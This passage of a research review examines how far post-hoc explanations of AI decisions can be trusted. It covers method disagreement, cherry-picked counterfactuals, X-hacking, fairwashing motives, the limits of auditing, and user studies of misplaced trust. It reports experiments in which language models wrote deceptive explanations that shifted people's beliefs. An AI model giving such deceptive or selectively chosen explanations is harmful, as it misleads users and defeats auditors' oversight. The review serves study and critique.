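One dataset covered 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven inputs such as age and number of prior offences. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated rankings of the inputs, so that inputs high on one list tended to be low on the other. The methods generally disagreed more on data about loan applicants, which had 20 inputs. On news articles, where each word is an input, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored large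 regions of a picture, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two methods that score individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

With only seven inputs, any two lists of the top five must have at least three in common, so feature agreement on the defendant data can never be very low. Two methods can also produce different lists without either being wrong, because some of the methods measure different things. A plain gradient shows how the score would respond to a tiny change in an input, while a Shapley value shows how much of the gap between the score and a baseline the input accounts for. This distinction is little help to a user who sees one list under the heading "main reasons" and does not know that another method would have produced a different one.

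In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction about a defendant. In 68 per cent of the comparisons, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When asked why they relied on one of them, participants cited the method's theory or how recently it had appeared about a third of the time, and about as often they said that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, so users may get ones that confirm what the developers already believed.

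The same study is weaker evidence about everyday practice, because only 14 people answered the question about how they resolve disagreements between explanations at work. Seven used an arbitrary personal rule of thumb, five had no solution, and two used some measure of accuracy. Krishna and colleagues report the first two groups together as 86 per cent of responses.

### Counterfactuals that leave an input out

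Counterfactuals give a provider even more freedom because each one mentions only some of the inputs. A full bar chart has a bar for gender, but a counterfactual can leave gender out, as the bank's explanation did in Martens and colleagues' example.

Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, compared ten algorithms that generate counterfactuals, together with SHAP and a rule-based method called Anchors. They used 40 datasets and two types of model, a random forest and a neural network. For each pairing of dataset and model, they used each method to explain 200 cases, producing 192,000 explanations in total.

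One example is a 26-year-old widow whom a model predicted to earn less than $50,000 a year. One algorithm changed only her capital gains, from nothing to $8,614. Another kept her capital gains the same and changed her marital status, family role, sex, age and education, which produced a contradictory description of a man who had never married and whose family role was "wife". Both counterfactual explanations are correct because each set of changes would have reversed the prediction. A bank with a similar model could use the explanation about capital gains and never mention sex.

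To find out how general this is, Brughmans and colleagues calculated how often a provider could keep a given input out of an explanation, or get it in, by choosing among the ten algorithms. Leaving an input out was easier than including it. On average, the provider could leave out a given input 99.6 per cent of the time. It could include one about 62 per cent of the time for the random forests and 63 per cent for the neural networks.

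The 99.6 per cent figure is high partly because counterfactuals are short. The most concise algorithm changed about 14 per cent of the inputs on average for the neural networks, so it left out about 86 per cent even without the other nine algorithms. The figure also covers only one input at a time, so it does not show how often a bank could keep sex, race and marital status out of the same explanation, as it might need to.

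### Equally accurate models with different reasons

A provider may also be able to choose between models. Suppose a lender sorts 100 past applicants into high and low bands, once by income and once by postcode. The two bands match for 96 of them. One model approves everyone in the high income band, and another approves everyone in the high postcode band. The models make the same decision about those 96 people and opposite decisions about the other four. If each model is right about two of the four, the models are equally accurate overall.

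For a rejected applicant among the 96, the income model's explanation is that her income is too low and her postcode made no difference. The postcode model's explanation is the reverse. Both explanations are perfectly faithful to their models, so demanding more faithful ones would still leave the lender free to choose between them. A lender that uses the income model can truthfully deny using postcodes, but it would mislead people if it presented the explanation as evidence that income, and not neighbourhood, determines who repays.

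A set of models that perform about equally well is called a *Rashomon set*, after the Japanese film in which people tell contradictory stories about a samurai's death. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024; published at ICML 2025) shows how an analyst can search such a set for a model with the explanation she wants. *AutoML* software, which builds and compares models automatically, makes the search much easier. The paper's title refers to p-hacking, in which researchers try many statistical analyses and report only the ones with significant results.

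Sharma and colleagues first tried this with standard software on 23 datasets. For each dataset, they trained a random forest with default settings and noted which input had the highest SHAP importance. They then ran AutoML for an hour and looked for more accurate models in which that input was no longer among the top three. They found none in about a third of the datasets. In a similar proportion, almost every more accurate model ranked the input below the top three. On a heart-disease dataset, an analyst could present greater height as lowering the predicted risk, although other models, including the original random forest, showed the opposite or no clear trend.

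They then built software to search for models that were highly accurate but gave a chosen input low importance. It targeted the four most important inputs in each dataset, 92 in all. For inputs whose importance could be manipulated, this guided search was on average about three times as fast as random sampling. In 15 of the 23 datasets, it pushed the top input out of the top three within an hour, and in 14 of those it did so in less than six minutes. For 20 of the 92 inputs, neither the guided search nor random sampling found a suitable model.

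The threefold speed-up measures how much effort a guided search saves compared with a blind one, not how often people manipulate explanations. A random forest with default settings is also a fairly weak baseline. When almost every better model ranks the inputs differently, the random forest's explanation may be the unusual one, and an analyst could have good reason to report another.

Sharma and colleagues found that manipulation depends on *redundancy*, meaning that several inputs carry the same information. In simulations, they could move importance from one input to another that largely duplicated it, without losing accuracy. They could not do this with an input whose information was not available elsewhere. Income and postcode are redundant for 96 of the lender's 100 applicants, so a model can use either. Sharma and colleagues argue that if all the inputs were completely independent,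 nobody could change the SHAP values in this way without changing the accuracy.

However, the choice of baseline can still change an explanation when the inputs are independent. The two baselines in the earlier example would give opposite explanations even if late payments and other loans were entirely unrelated.

The choice of AutoML software also affects how much explanations vary. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, compared the packages AutoGluon and H2O on 28 datasets. AutoGluon produced larger and more diverse sets of good models, but their explanations were stable. H2O produced smaller sets whose predictions and explanations varied much more, which left its users considerably more exposed to X-hacking. The number of good models is therefore not a reliable guide to how many different explanations a provider can choose from.

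### What providers could do, and why

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes three ways for a provider to influence an explanation without changing the model or the data. The provider can switch to a different technique, change the settings or implementation of its current one, or rerun a randomized algorithm until it produces a convenient explanation. Switching techniques between customers might attract attention because a bar chart looks nothing like a counterfactual, whereas a rerun keeps the same format. Some counterfactual software also lets the provider list the inputs that an explanation may mention, so a provider that leaves sex off the list will never get an explanation that reveals sex discrimination.

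Researchers have also shown that a provider can build a biased model whose explanations look harmless when checked with an auditor's tools. But Goethals and colleagues focus on choosing among technically correct explanations, partly because whoever provides an explanation may lack the authority to change the model.

They suggest seven motives, which they group under avoiding liability, promoting beliefs and increasing profit. The examples in the table are adapted from theirs.

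| Aim | Motive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid liability | Make an unfair model look fair (*fairwashing*) | A bank that favours one demographic group tells a rejected applicant to double her income |
| Avoid liability | Shift blame | A manufacturer's explanation of a failed operation leaves out a flaw in its surgical machine |
| Promote beliefs | Spread propaganda | A group that wants stricter immigration rules highlights language skills in a model of integration and plays down government support |
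| Promote beliefs | Put off unwanted applicants | An employer gives older applicants reasons they can do nothing about |
| Increase profit | Sell advertising | A job applicant learns that she needed Python, next to an advertisement for a Python course |
| Increase profit | Steer people to profitable choices | A lender suggests changes that lead to the interest rate that earns it the most |
| Increase profit | Keep users engaged | A platform gives each group reasons that fit its existing beliefs |

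The coaching app's hidden bonus steers people to profitable choices. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* had already warned that explanations of this type give decision makers "unchecked power" because they highlight only certain inputs.

Different counterfactuals can also be useful when everyone involved has the same goal, as Bordt, Finck and colleagues point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). A developer debugging her own company's model, for instance, may learn something from each one. The danger is greater in what the paper calls an adversarial context, such as a dispute between a bank and an applicant who suspects discrimination. Medical uses usually look cooperative, since doctor and patient both want the patient to get better, but the coaching app's contract gives its provider an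 interest that the user does not share.

The evidence for these motives is much weaker than the evidence for the opportunities. Goethals and colleagues describe scenarios rather than documented cases, and Sharma and colleagues say they have no evidence of X-hacking in practice. The measurements show that a provider can often find a misleading explanation with little effort. Researchers would have to audit real products to show that providers choose such explanations. Showing that users believe them would require experiments on people, such as Lakkaraju and Bastani's study of whether misleading explanations could persuade domain experts to deploy a racially biased model.

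### Whether an auditor could tell

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines a counterfactual as cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher by the criterion the provider is supposed to use. But the provider can look at the candidates before announcing its criterion.

In their example, a model rejects a loan application from a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. She would have got the loan if she had been a man with an income of €28,000. She would also have got it at 31 with a permanent job and an income of €26,000. The first counterfactual changes two inputs and the second changes three, but the second is slightly closer to her actual situation by a standard measure of overall distance (1.025 compared with 1.044). A bank that wants to hide the role of gender can therefore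 report the second and cite a reasonable policy of reporting the closest counterfactual.

Hinns and colleagues tested what an auditor could detect, using a standard dataset for predicting people's incomes. Their simulated provider avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status. In one test, the provider claimed to report the closest counterfactual and shared all its code, so the auditor could rerun the code and find closer ones. In another test, the provider claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes. The auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but after checking 100, it found eight where the provider had passed over a better counterfactual.

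Random variation makes cherry-picking harder to detect. Counterfactual software often makes random choices, which depend on a starting number called a seed. Hinns and colleagues ran one popular algorithm with many different seeds, with and without a ban on sensitive inputs. In 25 of 100 matched comparisons, the explanations under the ban needed fewer changes on average, even though the ban removes options. The algorithm stops at the first counterfactual that works, so a narrower search sometimes happens to find a shorter one. An auditor who relied on average quality could therefore conclude that the cherry-picked explanations were better.

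These experiments mainly use one dataset and one family of algorithms, but Hinns and colleagues also prove a more general result. If an auditor sees only the explanations, and the provider could have used any model, method and criterion, the auditor cannot determine whether an explanation is cherry-picked, because any alternative explanation could have come from some combination of model and method. Even with more information, an auditor can prove cherry-picking by finding a single better alternative, but can rule it out only by checking every alternative, including those the provider tried and never disclosed. For the same reason, reproducing an explanation exactly shows only that the stated procedure can generate it.

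Detection is easier when the provider has fewer options. Hinns and colleagues show that limiting the model's complexity can expose some omissions, because the reported counterfactuals may imply a decision rule too complicated for any permitted model. Banks that use simple scorecards nearly meet this condition, but Hinns and colleagues note that this is only a custom and that neither EU data protection law nor the AI Act requires it.

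To detect X-hacking, Sharma and colleagues propose that an auditor with the original data build many plausible models and plot how important the disputed input is in each. If the provider's reported value lies far outside the usual range, that is grounds for suspicion but not proof, since the auditor's models may not be representative. The check would work well against a provider that had found one unusual model among thousands. It would be much less useful against the lender with the income and postcode bands, because if half the plausible models relied on income and half on postcode, the lender could report either reason without standing out.

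## Experiments on what users think a system can do

The user of the coaching app thinks it monitors her glucose all the time. To show that an explanation caused a belief like this, researchers need a comparison group that gets no explanation, a system with a known limit, and a question about that limit. Few experiments have all three. Most ask users how competent or trustworthy a system seems, which doesn't show whether they are mistaken, because the system may deserve a high rating.

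### Systems that could not see colour

Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) used a design close to this one in *The Illusion of Competence*. They used three systems that answer a question about a picture and give a short reason. The systems date from 2018 to 2023 and are now outdated, but their designers built them specifically to explain their answers.

Sieker and colleagues secretly removed the colour from some pictures before the systems processed them, as if a camera had broken. Participants always saw the pictures in colour. The researchers used only questions that a system answered correctly with the colour picture and wrongly with the greyscale one, so the missing colour was the likely cause of each mistake. Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw the explanations. Each person judged 32 answers and rated from 1 to 5 how well the system recognised colours, shapes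 and materials, how well it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall.

Sieker and colleagues hoped the explanations would reveal the fault, since a system that cannot see colour might avoid colour words or get them wrong. But the systems named colours they could not see, and often guessed correctly. Asked which season a photograph showed, one answered autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". Trees are usually green, so the system could supply the word from its training. In other cases the colour was in the question. Asked whether a scene had more large yellow shiny objects than metal things, the same system answered yes and cited "a large yellow shiny cylinder". Of the 64 questions about computer-generated scenes, 59 contained a colour word.

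The table gives the range of average ratings across four combinations of system and picture set.

| Rating | Greyscale, answer only | Greyscale, with explanation | Colour, answer only | Colour, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises colours | 1.69–1.84 | 1.93–2.36 | 4.33–4.55 | 3.80–4.74 |
| Recognises shapes | 2.08–2.31 | 2.53–2.95 | 4.30–4.57 | 3.86–4.66 |
| Recognises materials | 1.71–2.11 | 2.32–2.82 | 4.20–4.45 | 3.84–4.58 |
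| Understands the scene | 1.83–2.16 | 2.23–2.61 | 4.23–4.67 | 3.86–4.58 |
| Is competent overall | 1.60–1.91 | 1.88–2.21 | 4.28–4.66 | 3.71–4.56 |

The first row is the best evidence that explanations created a false belief about a specific ability. The greyscale pictures gave the systems no information about colour, yet people who read the explanations rated the systems' colour recognition 0.24 to 0.63 points higher. The increases for shapes and materials are harder to interpret. Shapes are still visible in a greyscale picture, so a system that mentions a cylinder may have recognised one. People who saw only a wrong answer may have underrated that ability, in which case the explanations partly corrected them.

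The effect was also small compared with that of the missing colour. Ratings of the greyscale answers stayed in the lower half of the scale, while most average ratings of the colour answers were above 4. Participants judged about nine in ten greyscale answers to be wrong, with or without explanations. They also noticed that the explanations for those answers did not fit the pictures. They rated colour recognition slightly below the other abilities even without explanations, and on average this gap was a little wider with explanations. The explanations may therefore have helped people see which ability had failed, even though they also raised ratings of all the abilities.

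Sieker and colleagues' results for the colour pictures do not support their broad conclusion that explanations generally make a system seem more competent, whatever its actual performance. When the answers were right, explanations lowered the average competence rating of both systems tested on photographs, for one of them from 4.50 to 3.71. Perhaps people who see only an answer rate the system very high or very low, and a mediocre explanation pulls the rating towards the middle. This would explain much of the pattern without any general illusion of competence.

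The experiment also provides little evidence about long-term use. Participants saw a shuffled mixture of systems and pictures, so they could not get to know one system and notice that it always failed on colour. Their ratings reflect reactions to single answers more than settled mental models. The significance tests appear to treat each person's many ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

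### How often a language model is right

People also form beliefs about how likely a system's answers are to be correct, and researchers can compare those beliefs with the truth. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) did this with 301 people and three language models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Participants read a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers and did not show to participants.

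In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer as more likely to be correct only 59 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' confidence therefore contained information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey.

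On the multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were right more often than they were. It is less clear that explanations caused this overestimate, because no group saw the answers without them. The researchers also chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, including many on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got 55 per cent of its set right and PaLM2 got 50 per cent. Someone who expected a model to do as well as usual would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions even without reading an explanation.

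A second experiment varied the explanations directly. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third type stated only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On the same pairwise measure, they succeeded 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with the bare statements, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference between the two.

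The phrase "I am not sure" in an explanation lowered people's confidence, and "I am sure" raised it. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model that conveys its confidence accurately by keeping only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's actual confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. An explanation's tone seems to help users judge answers if the provider makes it match the model's confidence.

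Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, included a group that saw no explanations. The problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and the answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but probably not enough to check the answer. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, four of which were right.

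| What people saw with the answer | Answers judged right | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 53.8% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 66.0% | 58.3% |
| The full chain of thought | 64.5% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 57.3% | 60.4% |

People already overestimated the model without an explanation, and a one-sided argument increased the overestimate. The difference amounts to less than one extra answer per person, from about 4.6 out of eight to 5.3. However, every kind of explanation also made people's judgements slightly more accurate, so the explanations seem to have persuaded and informed them at the same time. The arguments for and against did as much for accuracy as the full chain of thought without making people more generous. (How often people accept wrong advice is a separate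 question from how often they think a system is right.)

Palod and colleagues set the model's accuracy at 50 per cent to make misplaced trust easy to detect. Believing most of the answers from a model that is usually right would be a much smaller mistake, so the size of the overestimate does not apply to the stronger models now in use.

### Explanations without content

A sentence containing "because" may persuade people even if it gives no real reason. In a psychology experiment, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. For a small job, 60 per cent agreed when she gave no reason, 94 per cent when she said it was because she was in a rush, and 93 per cent when she said only that it was because she had to make copies.

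Eiband, Buschek and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), using a mock-up of a nutrition app much like the coaching app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty explanations, such as that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third saw explanations with some content, such as that the app used her age, weight and height to calculate her calorie needs.

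On four of the five questions about trust, the median answer was 3 out of 5 without explanations and 4 with empty ones. With real explanations, the median was also 4 on most questions, but it was 5 when people were asked directly whether they trusted the algorithm. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad the app recommended for lunch, compared with four out of ten in each of the other groups.

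These results are only suggestive. All the participants had a background in IT, and each group had only ten people. If empty explanations made no difference to who chose the salad, a split at least as uneven as none and four would still occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time. One of the "empty" explanations also promised people the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". That reason is empty, but the four people in that group who chose the salad may have been responding to the promise, since they said they wanted the best possible result for the mother.

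Eiband and colleagues recommend that future experiments include a group that receives empty explanations. Without this group, researchers cannot tell whether people respond to an explanation's content or merely to its presence. The results of the Sieker experiment, for example, cannot be used to separate these two effects.

### High ratings and specific beliefs

Trust in the nutrition app was a general attitude that participants could hold without believing anything false about what the app did. Many later results also concern attitudes of this kind. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) studied explanations of Bayesian optimisation, in which software uses past results to suggest what to try next. Adding an explanation raised people's ratings of the system's reliability and competence, as well as their overall trust. The higher ratings might be a mistake or a reasonable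 response to learning how the system works, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

Even general ratings of a system do not always rise or fall together. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people to make meal-planning decisions for diabetes with an AI's help, and gave each of six groups a different kind of support. In the group of 18 that read text explanations, the average rating of the system's reliability rose from 4.72 to 5.56. The average accuracy rating rose from 5.11 to 5.44 and trust fell from 5.17 to 4.89, but neither change was statistically significant.

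The increase in reliability ratings was barely significant, and Chen and colleagues ran many such tests, so it could be due to chance. Participants also answered 20 questions with the AI between the two ratings, which may have changed their minds more than the explanations did. In any case, a provider could not infer from higher reliability ratings that users thought the system was right more often, let alone that they believed it could do something it could not.

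### Explanations that lower or improve people's estimates

Some explanations make a system look worse than it is. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students the output of a simulated classifier that labelled pictures of cats and dogs. The classifier was right 95 per cent of the time for half the students and 70 per cent for the rest. Some students saw no explanation, some saw highlights on telling features such as ears and snouts, and others saw highlights on the background or on nondescript patches of fur. After 40 pictures, the students predicted whether the system would get each of 50 new ones right, then estimated its accuracy as a percentage.

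Students who had seen the odd highlights underestimated the system on both measures. Those who had seen the sensible ones did not overestimate it compared with students who had seen none. Nourani and colleagues drew all the highlights by hand, but they point out that a real model might well rely on a patch of grass. A faithful explanation would then lead users to think the system less accurate than it is. This gives providers a motive to prefer plausible explanations to faithful ones, even when their systems work well.

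In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations lowered people's stated trust in a classifier that was right 97 per cent of the time and made no difference to trust in one that was right 3 per cent of the time. In Spillner, Ringe and colleagues' *My, my, how can I resist you?*, fewer people followed an AI's predictions about Eurovision songs when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations.

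The results may conflict because some participants could check the system's answers more easily than others. The students could count the classifier's mistakes because anyone can tell a cat from a dog, whereas few of the people judging exam answers could check them, so they had to rely mostly on the explanation. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and Sieker and colleagues' participants rated the system's colour recognition higher after reading explanations even though they could see that the answers were wrong.

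Explanations can also make people's estimates more accurate, as they did slightly for the exam answers. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) cites an experiment on stock prices in which explanations improved people's estimates of whether a classifier's outputs were correct.

### Feeling able to predict a system

Schuff and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure whether people feel able to predict a system's behaviour, with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." In an experiment with 200 people, they compared this feeling with the participants' actual predictions.

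The system judged whether a restaurant review was positive or negative by adding up scores for its words. It made systematic mistakes, for example with negation. Some participants saw the word scores as shading in a heatmap, and others saw them in a bar chart. Both explanations were faithful, because the system actually used these scores to reach its verdicts. After seeing 20 examples, participants predicted the system's verdicts on new sentences.

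People who had seen heatmaps felt better able to predict the system than people who had seen bar charts, but the type of explanation had no significant effect on how accurately they predicted it. People who had seen heatmaps also trusted the system less, so feeling able to predict a system is different from trusting it. For separate groups that saw no explanations, the researchers added random noise to the word scores. Those participants predicted the system less accurately but felt just as able to.

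Across all participants, the correlation between feeling able to predict the system and predicting it correctly was only 0.05, although a more complex analysis that accounted for trust and other factors found a modest link. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people relied on their own sense of whether a review sounded positive, which made the system seem familiar. The heatmaps may have increased people's sense of predictability, or the bar charts may have reduced it. The experiment cannot show which level was right, and the researchers do not claim that the heatmaps misled anyone.

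Hong and Roth (2026) ran a related test in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using explanations written by GPT-4, a model from 2023. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a variation on the question. For instance, the original question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the variation whether it could outrun a sports car. In a second phase, participants also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

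Participants predicted the model's answers more accurately when they saw explanations, and their written reasons for their guesses suggest that the explanations helped. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the explanations were shown in the second phase.

Hong and Roth also used language models in place of human participants, on a wider set of questions and explanations. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger model's by about 15. The stronger model already predicted fairly well without explanations, so it had less room to improve.

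## Experiments on whether users notice errors and danger

A user who misunderstands an AI system may still avoid harm if she notices when its advice is bad. To test whether explanations help users notice, researchers give people advice that is sometimes wrong and record how often they follow it. They need separate rates for right and wrong advice, because an explanation that raises both has made people more willing to follow the system without making them better at judging it.

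An explanation can raise people's overall accuracy even while making them miss more of the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. If an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to follow each answer, they gain seven correct answers and lose three, so their accuracy rises by four points. If the AI had been right on only 50 questions, the same change in behaviour would not have affected their accuracy.

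### Ordinary explanations of wrong advice

When an AI is much more accurate than the people it advises, anything that makes them follow it more also makes them more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants. The AI judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Its help improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

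For the reviews, those explanations were highlighted words. Language models can now write fluent paragraphs, and *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such paragraphs do any better. The study recruited 320 people online. Half predicted whether a person in an American census earned more than a certain amount, using facts such as age, education and marital status. The other half predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a course, using facts such as study time and absences.

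Each participant made 20 predictions with help from GPT-4o, which was correct for roughly 74 per cent of the incomes and 68 per cent of the students. One group saw only GPT-4o's predictions. The other three groups also saw explanations, which the researchers had told GPT-4o to write in a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive style. After every answer, participants learned whether they had been right.

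Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately, but neither happened. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the AI most often when the explanation was neutral, and only that group differed significantly in reliance from the people who saw no explanation. Reliance was lower with the extremely persuasive texts, which contained exaggerated and manipulative language, perhaps because people recognised that they were being pressured.

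The researchers then analyzed right and wrong predictions separately. All the groups followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so people could tell them apart to some extent. But with explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some groups more. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not test the difference statistically.

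Even if explanations made people follow right and wrong predictions more often by the same amount, accuracy should have risen a little. If people follow an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time five percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by two points, which could easily go undetected in an experiment of this size. The explanations may therefore have made people slightly more accurate by making them more compliant, or people may have complied more mainly when the AI was wrong, which cancelled the gain.

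Other results weakly suggest that the persuasive versions did harm. About 30 per cent of the people who saw a bare prediction or a neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23 per cent of those who saw either kind of persuasive text, but this difference was not statistically significant. People also took longer to answer after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing started only when the whole text was on the screen. The extra time did not make them more accurate.

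Marusich and colleagues also used more recent models to write explanations. They compared the texts and expect the newer explanations to produce similar results, but they did not test them on people.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Participants in online experiments have little reason to care whether a stranger passed a course. Doctors have more at stake and more relevant knowledge, so they might use explanations better. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in the United States written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

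In some cases the clinicians saw predictions from a standard AI model, and in others from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia based on a patient's age. Some clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. With the biased model, the heat map highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could have realised that something was wrong.

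| What clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from a baseline of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model's prediction | +2.9 points |
| Standard model's prediction and heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model's prediction | −11.3 points |
| Biased model's prediction and heat map | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered users' performance far more than the standard model raised it. The heat maps recovered about two of the 11 lost points, but this improvement was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a gain of seven points to a further loss of nearly three.

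The heat maps did not help clinicians notice wrong advice, although this is one of the main reasons to show a doctor an explanation. This failure differs from the one that Bansal and colleagues reported, because the heat maps did not clearly make clinicians more willing to accept wrong advice. The experiment used written cases, so it cannot show whether clinicians would have caught the errors at the bedside, where they could examine the patient and order more tests.

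### Explanations written to mislead

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied *deceptive explanations*, which are made to produce a false belief, unlike the explanations in the earlier experiments. They showed 589 Americans 20 news headlines each, some true and some false. Participants rated each headline from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their rating.

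One group saw only a verdict, such as "This is true", while the other also saw an explanation supporting it. About half the verdicts were wrong. GPT-3, a model several generations old, wrote the explanations. For example, one false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation said the organisation was launching a nationwide bus tour with stops in several cities, including Raleigh.

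These explanations gave reasons for believing the label. They could not describe how the AI had reached it, because the researchers had chosen the label themselves and told GPT-3 to complete the sentence. Chatbot users often see such justifications and can easily mistake them for accounts of how the system works.

The table gives the average final ratings implied by the paper's regression results.

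| Headline | AI's label | Label only | Label and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | "False" | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False | "True" | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | "True" | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True | "False" | 2.61 | 2.36 |

The AI's wrong labels affected belief more than its deceptive explanations did. A wrong label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. Adding a deceptive explanation increased each effect by 0.25 points. When the AI gave only wrong labels, people still believed the true headlines slightly more than the false ones, but adding explanations reversed this.

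The paper's text gives larger figures for true headlines, a drop of 1.72 points for the label and another 0.72 for the explanation. These are interaction terms, which measure differences between effects. A reader who mistook them for the effects themselves would think the explanations were almost three times as harmful as they were.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. People changed their ratings by 0.40 points more after a deceptive explanation than after an honest one if the headline was true, and by 0.29 points more if it was false. The researchers suggest that falsehoods are more persuasive because they are novel. A simpler reason is that someone who already thinks a headline is true has more to revise when an AI disagrees with her than when it agrees. If people's first guesses were mostly right, deceptive explanations would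 produce bigger changes even if they were no better at persuading.

The same team's preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), covers 1,192 people because it includes a second group who judged trivia statements. For trivia, adding a deceptive explanation to a wrong label had no significant further effect, so the main finding may hold only for some kinds of claim. The published paper omits the discussion of this result but keeps the trivia figures in its appendix.

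Danry and colleagues suggest that people care less about trivia and so need no explanation to accept a label. The figures are consistent with this, since a bare wrong label raised belief in false trivia by 1.19 points, much more than it did for headlines, which left less for an explanation to add. But some of the trivia materials were also faulty. In the preprint's example of a deceptive explanation, the AI correctly tells people that an aeroplane's black box is bright orange.

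#### Trust in wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested whether people trust wrong answers less than right ones when a language model defends both. Their 205 participants each saw 40 exam-style questions from subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics, along with an AI's answer to each question and an explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said whether they had based it mainly on the explanation, their own knowledge, their attitude to AI or something else.

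The paper measures what it calls the *trust miscalibration gap*, which is the average trust in wrong answers with misleading explanations minus the average trust in right answers with honest ones. A gap of zero means people trust both equally, and a positive gap means they trust the wrong answers more. Someone who could tell the wrong answers from the right ones would have a large negative gap.

| Main basis for the rating | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
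|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |

People said they had relied on the explanation for about 65 per cent of the answers, and in those cases they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. The paper presents this as its main finding. Across all answers, however, people trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones, so they noticed some of the errors.

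The near-zero gap also partly reflects how the researchers divided the data. A participant who spots a mistake because she knows the subject will probably say that she relied on her own knowledge, which removes her rating from the first row. The remaining ratings come disproportionately from people who had no independent way of telling whether the answer was right, so a small gap is to be expected.

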